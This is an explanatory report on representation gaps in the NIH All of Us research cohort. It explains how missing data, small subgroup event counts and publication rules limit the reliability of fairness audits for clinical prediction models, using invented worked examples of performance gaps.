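# Representation gaps in research cohorts such as All of Us and the reliability of fairness estimates for clinical models

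## Research cohorts, clinical prediction models and fairness audits

A research cohort is a group of people whose health researchers follow over time, usually by combining questionnaires, physical measurements, blood samples and medical records. Researchers use the largest cohorts to study the causes of disease and to build models that predict who will fall ill. They then run fairness audits, which check whether those models work as well for Black patients as for white patients, or for poor patients as for rich ones. An audit can only measure performance on the people in the data, so its results depend on who joined the cohort and what their records contain.

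All of Us, the main case here, is a cohort of US adults that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds and runs. *Diversity and inclusion for the All of Us research program* (Mapes, Foster and colleagues, 2020) described the plan to enrol at least one million participants and to seek out people whom earlier studies had missed.

### Volunteer cohorts and probability samples

All of Us participants answer surveys about their background, habits and health, and most agree to share their electronic health records. Many also give blood, urine or saliva samples, and laboratories sequence their genomes. Staff measure height, weight and blood pressure, and some participants add data from a wearable device such as a Fitbit.

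People join All of Us by two routes. Health-care provider organisations (a network of academic medical centres, community health centres and Veterans Affairs hospitals) recruit their own patients and send those patients' records to the programme. Any other adult living in the US can volunteer directly by signing up online, then visiting a partner site or posting a saliva sample. The first route probably favours people who already get care at these organisations, while the second probably favours people who have heard of the programme and are comfortable sharing their data online. Nobody knows the chance that a given American would end up in the cohort by either route.

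In a probability sample, statisticians know each person's chance of selection because they set it. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a US government survey, randomly selects counties, then neighbourhoods, households and individuals within them. Someone with a one-in-20,000 chance of selection is counted as 20,000 people, and weighting every respondent this way gives a picture of the whole country. The survey can also recruit a group above its population share (over-sampling), because the weights correct for this. Many of the people selected refuse, so the weights need further adjustment. But the statisticians know whom they asked, whereas All of Us has no list of the people who saw an invitation and ignored it.

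All of Us also set out to over-sample certain groups, which it calls "underrepresented in biomedical research" (UBR), but without known selection probabilities. Mapes and colleagues define UBR to include everyone other than non-Hispanic white people, as well as people aged 65 or older, those with a household income at or below twice the federal poverty level, those without a high school education, rural residents, people with disabilities, sexual and gender minorities, and people who cannot easily get or pay for care. Being female does not itself qualify someone as UBR, because women already make up more than half of participants in NIH-funded research. The programme expected 75% of the cohort to fall into at least one UBR group.

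The category "underrepresented in biomedical research" (UBR) is based on a loose comparison with past research. Mapes and colleagues acknowledged that most studies had never broken down their participants by the characteristics it covers, other than race and sex. Of the fifteen large cohorts they compared, thirteen had no available figures on household income. A fairness audit needs to compare the cohort with the target population, the people on whom the model will be used. A cohort can meet its UBR goal and still contain few patients like those a particular clinic sees.

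### Building and testing a clinical prediction model

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient to estimate a probability. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, distinguish diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate the chance of an outcome over a set period. The medical literature contains many models of both kinds, but few have changed practice. Matos and colleagues name QRISK3 as one exception. British doctors use it to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke.

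*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) compared methods for reducing unfairness using models that predict stroke within two years in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely. To build such a model, a developer picks a starting date for each patient, such as the date of diagnosis, and gathers the age, blood pressure, past illnesses and medication recorded by then. The developer then checks the next two years of the same record for a stroke, which counts as an event. A fitting procedure, which may be an ordinary regression or a machine-learning method, searches for the combination of predictors that best separates the patients who had an event from those who did not.

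A flexible model can also overfit, meaning that it learns quirks of the patients it was fitted to, and its accuracy on those patients then overstates how well it will perform on others. Developers therefore set some people aside before fitting, often about a fifth, and measure performance only on these held-out people. Some use cross-validation, which rotates the held-out portion until everyone has been held out. External validation is a stricter test that uses patients from another hospital, another country or a later period. An audit also uses held-out people, split by group, so its sample size for each group is the number held out in that group, which can be far smaller than the cohort.

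### Performance measures and fairness gaps

Suppose a stroke model sorts its held-out patients into three bands by predicted risk, and a clinic flags everyone in the high band for treatment. The counts below are invented.

| Band (predicted risk) | Group A, stroke | Group A, no stroke | Group B, stroke | Group B, no stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (30%), flagged | 60 | 140 | 9 | 21 |
| Medium (10%) | 30 | 270 | 7 | 53 |
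| Low (2%) | 10 | 490 | 4 | 106 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 20 | 180 |

In group A, the model flags 60 of the 100 people who have the event, so its sensitivity, or true positive rate, is 60%. It also flags 140 of the 900 people who do not have the event, a false positive rate of 15.6%. Of the 200 people flagged, 60 go on to have the event, so the positive predictive value is 30%. All three measures depend on which risk bands the clinic flags. If it also flagged the medium band, sensitivity in group A would rise to 90% and the false positive rate to 45.6%.

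AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does without a line. It is the probability that the model ranks a random person with the event above a random person without it. In symbols, with R for the predicted risk and Y for the outcome:

AUROC = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0)

Group A contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. In 60,300 of them, the person who had the stroke is in the higher band. In another 21,400, both people are in the same band, and each tie counts as half by convention. The score is therefore (60,300 + 10,700) / 90,000 = 0.79. A random ranking would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

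Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. In group A, the model predicted a 30% risk for 200 people, 10% for 300 and 2% for 500, which implies 100 strokes, and 100 occurred. A model can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. If the developer halved every predicted risk, the AUROC would not change, but the model would predict half as many strokes as occur.

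A fairness gap is the difference in one of these measures between groups, or, with more than two groups, usually the highest value minus the lowest. Repeating the arithmetic for group B gives this:

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| False positive rate | 15.6% | 11.7% | 3.9 points |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
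| Strokes that occurred ÷ strokes predicted | 1.00 | 1.16 | 0.16 |

The model is fair to group B by positive predictive value, since flagged patients have the same 30% risk in either group and a doctor can read a flag the same way. It is unfair to group B by sensitivity, since it misses 55% of the strokes in that group and 40% in group A. The calibration row points to underestimated risk as a cause. The model predicted about 17 strokes in group B, but 20 occurred, mostly because people in the low band were at higher risk than it estimated.

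An auditor can't require every row to be zero. If strokes were half as common in group B as in group A, a model with the same sensitivity (60%) and false positive rate (15.6%) in both groups would have a positive predictive value of 30% in group A and about 17% in group B. The auditor therefore has to choose which measure matters for the decision at hand. Matos and colleagues counted 62 measures in the literature.

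Researchers commonly compute a separate AUROC for each group. Wang, Hong and colleagues point out in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* that this only compares members of a group with each other, while a clinic applies one cut-off to everybody. In the invented example, the model ranks a group A patient who has a stroke above a stroke-free group B patient 82% of the time (counting ties as half), but ranks a group B patient who has a stroke above a stroke-free group A patient 71% of the time. That difference is about twice the 0.05 gap in the table. Wang and colleagues propose one figure per group, based on every pair in which at least one person belongs to that group. They tried it on PREVENT, a recent US equation for cardiovascular risk, and found differences between groups that did not appear in the usual within-group figures.

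### Who asks for audits

Two sets of voluntary guidelines call for this kind of evaluation. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for studies of prediction models, was published in 2024 as an update to the 2015 TRIPOD guideline. Under it, authors report performance with confidence intervals, including for key sociodemographic subgroups, and describe anything they did to make the model fairer. The STANDING Together recommendations, from an international group concerned with bias in health data, go further on subgroups. As Souligne and colleagues summarise them, people who use health datasets should evaluate a model in the groups that matter for its context, look for unequal performance in those and other groups, and report any method they used to change performance across groups. In July 2026 Souligne and colleagues still treated these recommendations as the recent guidance in the field, but noted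 that they do not specify which remedy a developer should pick. Matos and colleagues similarly criticise both documents for handling fairness definitions and measures cautiously and with very little specificity. An author can comply by reporting a subgroup AUROC based on only a few events.

In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which include most hospitals. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under that law with a section on decision tools (45 CFR 92.210, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, 2024). The tools include calculators, equations, algorithms and risk assessments (law firm Manatt, *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*).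 The section took effect on May 1, 2025, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte (*Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance*, 2025).

The section generally bans discrimination through such tools and adds two duties. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The section does not require an audit, name a performance measure or set a maximum gap. The duty to look for race-related risk does not cover a model that leaves race out of its inputs, however badly it performs for Black patients, although the general ban still applies.

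The decision-tool section remains in force after two recent changes to the surrounding law. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck out the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list the decision-tool section among the affected provisions, and the department stated that the rest of the rule remains in force. In June 2026 HHS added that it would continue to enforce the remaining protections. Then, on July 23, 2026, HHS ended liability for disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent, under its regulations for a different statute, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of services for older people, noted that the change is limited to Title VI. Its effects may reach further, because Section 1557 borrows its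 ban on race discrimination and some of its enforcement mechanisms from Title VI. It is therefore unclear how actively the department would now pursue a case based only on unequal error rates. The department said it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it judges whether discrimination was intentional, so a measured fairness gap could still count against a hospital.

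### What an audit result depends on

Whoever asks for it, an audit figure is only as good as the data under it, and it needs three things from them.

Each group must contain enough events for a reliable estimate. In the example, group B's sensitivity is based on 20 strokes. If the model had caught two more of them, group B's sensitivity would have been 55% and the gap between the groups would have shrunk from 15 points to 5. Catching two more strokes in group A would have raised its sensitivity by only 2 points. Readers cannot see this difference from the total of 1,200 patients.

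The participants in each group must also resemble that group in the target population. Suppose the volunteers from group B are healthier and see doctors more often than most of group B. Their records will be fuller, which may make their strokes easier to predict. The audit would then show a smaller gap than exists in clinical practice. Unrepresentative volunteers could also make the audit overstate the gap.

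The records must also contain the true outcome, because every measure in the table is calculated as if the recorded outcome were correct. Matos and colleagues describe the best-known failure, which Obermeyer and colleagues found in a model that US health systems used to identify patients who needed extra care. The model predicted future health-care costs as a proxy for future health needs. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients, and the model underestimated their needs. An audit that compared its predictions with recorded costs would have found little wrong, since Black and white patients with the same score later cost about the same. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with measures of how ill the patients were.

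## Who All of Us has enrolled and who it has missed

All of Us had enrolled more than 883,000 people by June 30, 2026, when NIH (2026) announced the programme's largest data release so far. Researchers can use the release, CDRv9 (version nine of the programme's Curated Data Repository), to study 747,028 of them. It includes only people who had joined by January 1, 2025 and completed The Basics, an opening survey about their background. The All of Us Research Program had already counted 834,000 consented participants in August 2024, so at least 87,000 people joined before the cut-off but are not in the data, presumably because they never finished the survey.

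Tang, Samarakoon and colleagues report in *2025Q4R6 v9 Data Characterization Report* that 56.0% of survey respondents gave their race as White and 62.6% gave their sex as female. About a fifth were in their sixties, and 22.6% held an advanced degree. The cohort includes 31,798 people (4.3%) who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or together with another category. Tang and colleagues warn that the cohort may not represent the US population and leave researchers to correct for the differences.

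They also treat the participants who shared health records, genomes or Fitbit data as demographically similar to the whole cohort, because no characteristic differed by 10% or more. They admit that this threshold is arbitrary. If it means ten percentage points, a group that makes up 3% of the cohort could be missing entirely from the health records without the difference reaching the threshold.

### What the 86% figure counts

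NIH reported that more than 645,000 people in the release, or 86%, come from communities historically underrepresented in research. The programme classes participants as underrepresented in biomedical research (UBR) if they meet at least one of a set of conditions, largely those that Mapes and colleagues described. The All of Us Research Program's *How does All of Us assess diversity* groups the conditions under eight headings: ancestry, age, sexual and gender minorities, income, education, geography, disability and health care. Age is assessed as of the day of consent. The health-care condition covers anyone who has no insurance, has no source of primary care, or did not get needed care in the past 12 months because of certain barriers.

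NIH named women among the underrepresented communities in its June announcement, but the UBR definition still does not include being female, and the 86% figure almost certainly leaves it out too. *Discovery Through Scale* (Lunt, 2024) put the UBR share at over 87% in May 2024. *The All of Us Research Program* (Mendoza, 2024), a set of slides from April 2024, divides UBR into categories, none of them for women. If being female did count, the figure would be about 95%, assuming women make up the same share of the other 14% as of the whole cohort.

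Because people can qualify as underrepresented in biomedical research (UBR) in so many ways, the label will cover most people in almost any cohort. If eight factors each applied to 15% of people independently, 73% of people would have at least one. The real factors tend to occur together, but some are much more common than 15%. Borza, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Computational strategic recruitment for representation and coverage* that a cohort that matched the US adult population perfectly would be 54.6% UBR on race, ethnicity and age alone.

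The UBR label therefore covers many people who are not usually considered neglected, such as a retired white surgeon of 70 in a Boston suburb. In the published CDRv9 totals, about 169,000 participants hold an advanced degree and only about 102,000 participants fall outside the label, so at least 66,000 participants with advanced degrees are classed as UBR.

The headline figure also depends on the thresholds the programme uses. Mendoza's slides set the income condition at $25,000 a year or less, whereas 200% of the poverty level is more than $30,000 even for someone living alone. In those slides, the largest UBR category covered 47.5% of participants and the smallest 0.02%. An auditor checking whether a model works for rural or uninsured patients needs the number for that category.

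### Shares of the cohort and shares of the country

The most widely cited comparison of All of Us with the US population is now several years old. *Representation of Race and Ethnicity in a Contemporary US Health Cohort*, a preprint by Kathiresan, Cho and colleagues, compared 358,705 people from the sixth data release, who had joined by January 2022, with the 2020 population. *JAMA Cardiology* published the study in September 2023 as *Representation of Race and Ethnicity in the Contemporary US Health Cohort* and added an erratum that December, so anyone quoting the journal's figures should check them against the correction. The figures here are from the preprint, and a Physician's Weekly summary of the journal version gives the same cohort total and number of Asian participants.

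| Group | Share of All of Us | Share of US population | Representation ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 16.3% | 18.7% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Non-Hispanic Asian | 3.5% | 5.9% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 20.4% | 12.1% | 1.70 | 1.88 |
| Non-Hispanic White | 57.3% | 57.8% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Other, including multiracial | 2.4% | 5.5% | 0.44 | 0.43 |

People who cite the study usually quote the odds ratios in the last column, and the preprint itself describes Black participants as overrepresented "by 1.88-fold". An odds ratio divides the odds of belonging to a group in the cohort by the odds in the population, while the representation ratio divides the group's share of the cohort by its share of the population. The two nearly agree for small groups and small differences, but not for Black participants. All of Us has 1.70 times as many Black participants as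 a proportional cohort of the same size would have.

The population column also includes children, while all the All of Us participants in the study were adults. This affects the comparison most for Hispanic people, who are younger on average. Borza and colleagues put the Hispanic share of people aged 20 and over at 16.7%, which gives the cohort's 16.3% a ratio of about 0.98. Most of the Hispanic shortfall in the table therefore comes from including children in the population figures. The Asian shortfall remains, since Asian people make up 6.5% of the same adult population.

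Even an accurate ratio can hide differences within a group. Among the 96,268 participants for whom Kathiresan and colleagues had genetic ancestry estimates, 2,094 had mostly East Asian ancestry and 955 had mostly South Asian ancestry. They also found that participants who identified as Hispanic were genetically very mixed. A model might work well for one part of such a group and badly for another, and a single figure for the whole group would not show this difference.

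These shares have probably not shifted much since 2022. The share of White participants fell from 57.3% to 56.0%, although the two studies may count Hispanic White people differently. Of the participants with a whole genome sequence in CDRv9, 3.4% identified as Asian.

Race isn't the only gap, or even always the largest. Borza and colleagues took the 269,862 participants whom they could trace to one of 50 recruiting hospital systems, and compared them with Census estimates for July 2022. Dividing their shares gives the following ratios:

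| Group | Share of All of Us | Share of US adults | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–44 | 30.0% | 44.3% | 0.68 |
| Aged 45–64 | 36.5% | 32.7% | 1.12 |
| Aged 65 and over | 33.5% | 23.0% | 1.46 |
| Women | 61.5% | 50.9% | 1.21 |
| Men | 38.5% | 49.1% | 0.78 |

Men have a lower ratio than Hispanic people do in the first table, but neither NIH's announcement nor the UBR definition mentions them.

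UK Biobank, the British cohort that researchers most often compare with All of Us, is much less diverse. Its roughly 500,000 participants are almost all of white European ancestry, according to The Next Web's *NIH unveils the world's largest genomics-and-health database* (2026). It invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% of them joined. Fry and colleagues compared these volunteers with national statistics in 2017 and found that they smoked less, were less often obese and lived in less deprived areas. At ages 70 to 74, their death rate was 46% below the national rate for men and 56% below it for women. All of Us recruits many of its participants through hospitals and clinics, where ill people are easier to find, so it may not overrepresent healthy people as UK Biobank does.

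### Matching the country or having enough of everyone

Besides its 75% target for UBR groups, All of Us aimed to draw 45% of its participants from racial and ethnic minorities. It did not specify which minorities, so a cohort could reach 45% with no Asian participants. Borza and colleagues proposed two more precise goals, representativeness and coverage. A cohort is representative when its mix of people matches the country's. It has good coverage when even its smallest group has many members, and coverage is highest when all groups are the same size.

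No cohort can both represent the population perfectly and cover every group equally, because the country's population groups differ in size. A perfectly representative cohort of 1,000 people would include only 18 people aged 85 or over, too few to study. A cohort with perfectly equal coverage would be about 90% racial and ethnic minorities, who make up 37% of the adult population.

Borza and colleagues measure the distance from each ideal with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If cᵢ is group i's share of the cohort C, and pᵢ its share of the population P, then

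KLD(C‖P) = Σ cᵢ ln(cᵢ / pᵢ)

The score is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ. In the paper's example of a country that is 40% young and 60% old, a cohort split evenly between young and old scores 0 on coverage but 0.02 on representativeness. A cohort that is 45% young scores 0.005 on both.

They then combined the two distances into one objective, which a recruiter would try to make as small as possible:

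f = √[ (KLD(C‖P) − 0.04)² + (KLD(C‖U) − 0.909)² ]

Here U is the uniform distribution, in which every group has an equal share. The target distances are 0.04 from the population and 0.909 from equal shares. Borza and colleagues chose them by trying 40 pairs of targets in simulation. For 11 pairs, the simulated cohort beat the real one on both measures, and they took the middle pair of those 11. They did not know what All of Us had tried to optimise, so the objective reflects their guess at the balance the programme wanted.

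To apply the objective, Borza and colleagues divided people by three age bands, two genders, five races and Hispanic or non-Hispanic ethnicity. This makes 60 combined groups, so an equal share would be 1.67% each. In the real cohort, 35 of the 60 groups had a share between their Census share and the equal share, a range Borza and colleagues call the target zone.

A group in the target zone can still have fewer members than its population share would give it. The zone lies above the Census share for small groups and below it for large ones, such as non-Hispanic white men under 45, because equal shares would shrink every large group. The count of 35 is also uncertain, because half of the 60 groups are Hispanic people divided by race, and nearly 85% of Hispanic participants had not picked a race that the study could match to Census categories. Borza and colleagues assigned each of them a race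 at random, in proportion to the races reported by Hispanic participants of the same age and gender.

The shortfalls are easier to trust for groups well below the zone. Non-Hispanic Asian people and Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders consistently fell short of both shares, and within these groups there were fewer men than women relative to the population. Younger people were also scarcer than older ones. The ratios from the same data are 0.58 for Asian people, 0.68 for people aged 20 to 44 and 0.78 for men. If these three shortfalls were independent, they would multiply, giving a ratio of about 0.31 for Asian men aged 20 to 44. The 269,862 participants would then include about 1,200 of these men, compared with about 3,800 in a proportional cohort.

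Borza and colleagues simulated what would have happened if All of Us had shifted recruiting effort among its 50 hospital systems every three months. At each step, their algorithm estimated the mix of people each system would bring in, divided the effort to minimise f, drew simulated recruits from the mix that had actually joined there, and updated its estimates. After 21 rounds, the simulated cohort's divergence from the population fell from 0.183 to 0.151, its divergence from equal shares fell from 1.045 to 0.956, and 41 groups were in the target zone.

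The choice of site affected representation. Of the three systems in New York City, only one had recruited Asian participants at or above their Census share. But the simulation assumes that a site can recruit many more people and still attract the same mix. Three sites would have needed about ten times as many participants as they recruited, which Borza and colleagues concede may not be feasible. Their method also provided no information about people who declined to join the programme.

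### Groups that researchers may be unable to identify

The cohort that Borza and colleagues studied contained no American Indian or Alaska Native people, because All of Us had left them out of the data it gave researchers. Tribal leaders had raised concerns about sharing these participants' data, and the programme paused work in response, according to the All of Us Research Program's *2023 Tribal Consultation Report*. Auditors could not have tested a model on this group with the release that Borza and colleagues used, which held data up to 2022. All of Us has published two major releases since, in February 2025 and June 2026. CDRv9 includes these participants' data, so the data first became available in one of those two releases.

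The 31,798 American Indian and Alaska Native participants in CDRv9 are not representative of that population as a whole. All of Us does not recruit on Tribal land, although people who live there can join online or at a centre elsewhere. It also does not check Tribal enrolment, and the survey category includes Central and South American Indian people, listing Aztec and Mayan among its examples. The All of Us Research Program's *Working with All of Us data* reports that early comparisons with data volunteered by Tribes found substantial differences in income, access to care and other characteristics. It advises researchers not to generalise from these participants to the wider population. An audit on CDRv9 could therefore find that a model works well for American Indian patients in cities but provide little evidence of how well it would work at a clinic on a reservation.

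An auditor's options for studying sexual and gender minorities in All of Us depend on the level of data access. The Registered Tier has more privacy protection and less detail than the Controlled Tier. In the Registered Tier, the All of Us Research Program's *Sex, gender, and sexual orientation generalizations* puts gay, lesbian and bisexual participants in one category with everyone who skipped the question or preferred not to answer. It groups transgender and non-binary participants with non-responders in the same way, including a transgender man who ticks only "man", because his answer differs from his sex at birth. The programme also deletes diagnosis codes that would reveal someone's status. A researcher with this data can compute an error rate for "non-straight orientation, prefer not to answer, or skipped", but that rate would not describe any real group of patients.

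The Controlled Tier includes full answers on gender identity and sexual orientation, under the All of Us Research Program's *Participant Privacy Protections* as of June 2026. It also includes detailed ethnic categories, such as Hmong and Filipino, which the Registered Tier removes. So researchers can still audit these groups if their institution has agreed to the extra terms.

Researchers may not have data on sexual orientation and gender identity for future All of Us participants. The Williams Institute counted 360 federal data collections that dropped at least one question on these subjects between January 2025 and January 2026 (*Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections*, 2026). Everyone in CDRv9 joined before that period, so the release doesn't show whether All of Us still asks new participants these questions.

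### Less money and fewer new participants

The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the budget of All of Us had fallen by 72% since 2023, but did not give the amounts. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which supplied most of the money, fixed its contributions ten years in advance: $419 million for fiscal year 2023, $235 million for 2024, $36 million for 2025 and $31 million for 2026, the final year, which ended on September 30. All of Us had about $541 million in total in 2023, so the $388 million drop in Cures Act money would by itself have cut its budget by 72%. Congress did not make up the difference from other sources. More than 50 medical organisations have written to Congress to warn that much of what the programme has built could be lost.

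Enrolment has slowed as the budget has shrunk. All of Us gained about 115,000 people a year between its opening in May 2017 and August 2024, but only about 27,000 a year from then until June 2026. In May 2026 its chief executive, Josh Denny, still listed one million participants by the end of the year as a goal. At the recent pace, the programme would reach that number in late 2030. *Advancing Cross-NIH Science Through Shared Genomic and Real-World Data Infrastructure* (Denny, 2026) sets out priorities for this year that mostly concern people who have already joined. The programme wants more than 300,000 of them to be actively engaged, and has marked a future round of repeat data collection "funds permitting".

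New recruits are unlikely to fix the gaps. If Asian people still make up 3.5% of everyone enrolled, All of Us would need to add about 22,000 Asian participants, and nobody else, to match their 5.9% share of the population. That is more than 80% of the number who now join in a year.

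## Why a large cohort can leave only a few events per group

A fairness audit can use only participants who have the kinds of data the model needs, have the disease or take the drug it concerns, and stay under observation long enough for an event to appear in their records. Each requirement excludes people, and some groups lose far more than others. The All of Us release of February 2025, CDRv8, included 22,400 Asian participants. An audit of a model that predicts bleeding in people on antidepressants could use 183 of them, of whom about 10 probably bled.

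### Missing records, genomes and survey answers

CDRv9, the current release, includes 747,028 people. The All of Us Research Program's *Curated Data Repository (CDR) version 9 Release Notes* report that more than 600,000 of them have physical measurements, 535,000 have a whole genome sequence and 68,000 have Fitbit data. NIH counts nearly 482,000 health records. The table compares these totals with the rates that Tang and colleagues give for American Indian and Alaska Native participants. Its genomic row also covers genotyping arrays, a cheaper test that reads selected points in the genome.

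| Data available in CDRv9 | All participants | American Indian or Alaska Native participants |
|---|---|---|
| Opening survey | 100% (747,028) | 100% (31,798) |
| Physical measurements | 80% | 78.3% |
| Genome sequence or genotyping array | at least 74% | 69.5% |
| Health record | 64.5% | 63.3% |
| Fitbit data | 9.1% | 10.1% |
| All of these except Fitbit data | 57.0% (425,831) | 53.5% (17,021) |
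| All of these | 5.8% (43,374) | 5.8% (1,848) |

The two columns are close, so on these figures American Indian and Alaska Native participants do not drop out much faster than anyone else, but they start from a smaller number. Suppose 5% of the 1,848 people in the bottom row had a certain disease, and 9% of those patients went on to have the event a model predicts. That would leave about eight events in the whole group to split between training and test sets.

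Researchers do not receive a health record for every participant who agrees to share one. *Long-Term Engagement of Diverse Study Cohorts in Decentralized Research* (Yadav, 2025) reports that 94.6% of the 329,038 participants in a 2021 release had agreed, but researchers had records for only about 82%. People who join online have to arrange the transfer themselves. The share with a record has since fallen to 64.5%, perhaps because more of the later recruits joined online.

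In that 2021 release, Black and Hispanic participants were more likely than white participants to have a health record but less likely to complete optional surveys. Yadav found that 52.7% of white participants completed the survey on access to health care, compared with 38.7% of Asian, 20.7% of Hispanic and 15.8% of Black participants. A model that uses only health records can therefore draw on a fairly diverse group, but requiring survey answers as well may make that group less diverse.

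*Subtyping Social Determinants of Health in the "All of Us" Program* (Bhavnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included only participants with valid answers to 98 survey questions on matters such as income, housing, food and discrimination. Only 12,913 of 372,397 people qualified. About 5.6% of white participants did, but only 0.7% of Black participants, so the Black share of the data fell from 19.7% to 3.7%, or 482 people. The remaining data on poverty and discrimination came overwhelmingly from white people. Part of the loss occurred because the programme had only recently added a survey on these subjects and sent it out last.

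### Fitbit data and the WEAR study

Wearable data cover the fewest participants of the main data types in All of Us, and the programme has tried to correct who is represented in them. Through Bring Your Own Device, people who already own a Fitbit share its data, including data from before they joined. In the WEAR study (Wearables Enhancing All of Us Research), All of Us gave free Fitbits to invited participants who belonged to at least one UBR group and had a smartphone or tablet. WEAR started as a pilot in February 2021, expanded in the spring of 2023 and stopped enrolling on December 1, 2024.

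In *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset*, Patten, Preble and colleagues (2026) compared the two sets of people in CDRv8. They kept the 54,509 people with at least four days of usable activity data.

| | Own Fitbit | WEAR | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32,035 | 22,474 | 54,509 |
| White | 77.3% | 55.1% | 68.1% |
| Black | 5.5% | 9.7% | 7.2% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 4.4% | 10.9% | 7.1% |
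| Asian | 3.2% | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 62 people | 130 people | 192 people |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | under 20 people | under 20 people | 25 people |
| Household income under $25,000 | 9.0% | 23.4% | 15.0% |
| Aged 65 or over | 18.5% | 34.2% | 25.0% |
| Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs | 7.7% | 15.8% | 11.2% |

Over-sampling in WEAR more than doubled the number of Black, Hispanic and Asian participants with activity data and brought in many more people who were poor, old or disabled. But the white share of WEAR was about the same as in the whole cohort, and the Black share was smaller. This is less surprising given that the UBR label covers 86% of participants, so inviting anyone with the label does little to favour the groups with the fewest Fitbits.

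The table includes 192 American Indian or Alaska Native people, while the CDRv9 rate of 10.1% implies about 3,200 with Fitbit data. CDRv9 is a larger release, but most of the difference probably comes from how each study defined the group. Patten and colleagues put people who chose several categories in a separate "multiple populations" group, while Tang and colleagues counted anyone who chose American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with other categories.

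Data in *Demographic and Socioeconomic Factors Associated with Fitbit Ownership* (Carrier and Navalta, 2026) show the effect of this choice. Among 633,547 participants in CDRv8, 8.3% had a Fitbit device on record. The rate was 11.7% for people of more than one race, 11.2% for Asian participants, 10.3% for white participants and 4.1% for Black participants. It works out at 4.3% for the 8,973 people whose only recorded race was American Indian or Alaska Native. The 10.1% figure therefore probably depends heavily on multiracial participants, and may be a poor guide to people who identify only as American Indian or Alaska Native.

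Carrier and Navalta's count only approximates ownership. It includes everyone with an entry in the device table, so it counts people who got a free Fitbit and leaves out owners who chose not to share data. It also misses about 6,000 people who shared Fitbit data without any device information.

Carrier and Navalta's models of ownership by local income had a more serious gap. All of Us withholds area-level data for people in certain small populations, including on Tribal lands. In CDRv8 this removed all 8,973 American Indian or Alaska Native participants and 17,760 of the 30,963 participants of more than one race. They reported these people separately and did not try to fill in the missing values, because nobody in the American Indian or Alaska Native group had data from which to estimate them. An auditor who wanted to adjust a model's error rates for neighbourhood poverty would have the same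 problem.

Linking Fitbit data to health records shrinks the groups again. *11 million days of longitudinal Fitbit data reveal novel future health insights* (Fulda, Waxse and colleagues, 2026) started with 351,212 participants with health records, of whom 29,303 also had suitable Fitbit data. The Black share of participants fell from 16.5% to 7.8% and the Hispanic share from 15.2% to 6.3%.

Fulda and colleagues also found that a full year of Fitbit data was available for 79.1% of people with their own device but only 18.6% of WEAR participants. If those rates held within each racial group, requiring a full year would cut the number of Black participants from 2,299 to about 820, and their share to 6%. Much of this difference may be temporary. WEAR grew fastest from April 2023, and the data stopped on October 1 of that year, so many people had had their Fitbit for less than a year. CDRv9 runs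 15 months longer, but it also shows that about a quarter of the 45,460 people who agreed to join WEAR have no Fitbit data at all, which more time will not fix. Tang and colleagues attribute this to ordering problems and to people who gave up, never wore the device or never synced it.

Patten and colleagues studied how a leg fracture affects daily steps. They found 2,476 people with both a fracture in their health record and Fitbit data. To select serious injuries, they required fracture records on at least five separate days. They also required step data on at least 300 of the 360 days around the injury. Only 61 people were left. If these people had the same racial mix as the activity cohort, about four were Black and three were Asian.

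### The rule against publishing small counts

An auditor may also be unable to publish results for a small group. The All of Us Research Program's *Data and Statistics Dissemination Policy* bars researchers from publishing any count of participants from 1 to 20, since readers might be able to identify people in such small groups. A count of zero is allowed. Researchers also can't publish percentages or other figures that would let someone calculate a forbidden count. To comply, they may merge groups, use broader categories or blank out cells. They can also ask for an exception, though the programme says it will rarely grant one.

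This is why the number of Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander people appears only as "under 20" for each source of Fitbits. Patten and colleagues also obscured some larger numbers in the same table so that nobody could work out the hidden ones by subtraction.

The rule affects audits more than it affects most research because audits depend on the number of events. In the invented example of a stroke model, group B had 200 patients and 20 strokes, of which the model caught 9. An All of Us researcher could not publish the 20 or the 9. They also could not report that 10% of the 200 patients had a stroke, because readers could then calculate the 20. They could calculate the group's sensitivity privately, but would have trouble publishing it with enough detail for readers to judge its reliability.

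When a group has too few events, researchers often merge it with others or drop it. *Improved breast cancer risk prediction using chromosomal-scale length variation*, a study of an All of Us model, had data on several hundred Black women with breast cancer. It had too few Asian, Middle Eastern and Native Hawaiian cases to examine separately, so it combined them with people of unknown race in an "other" category.

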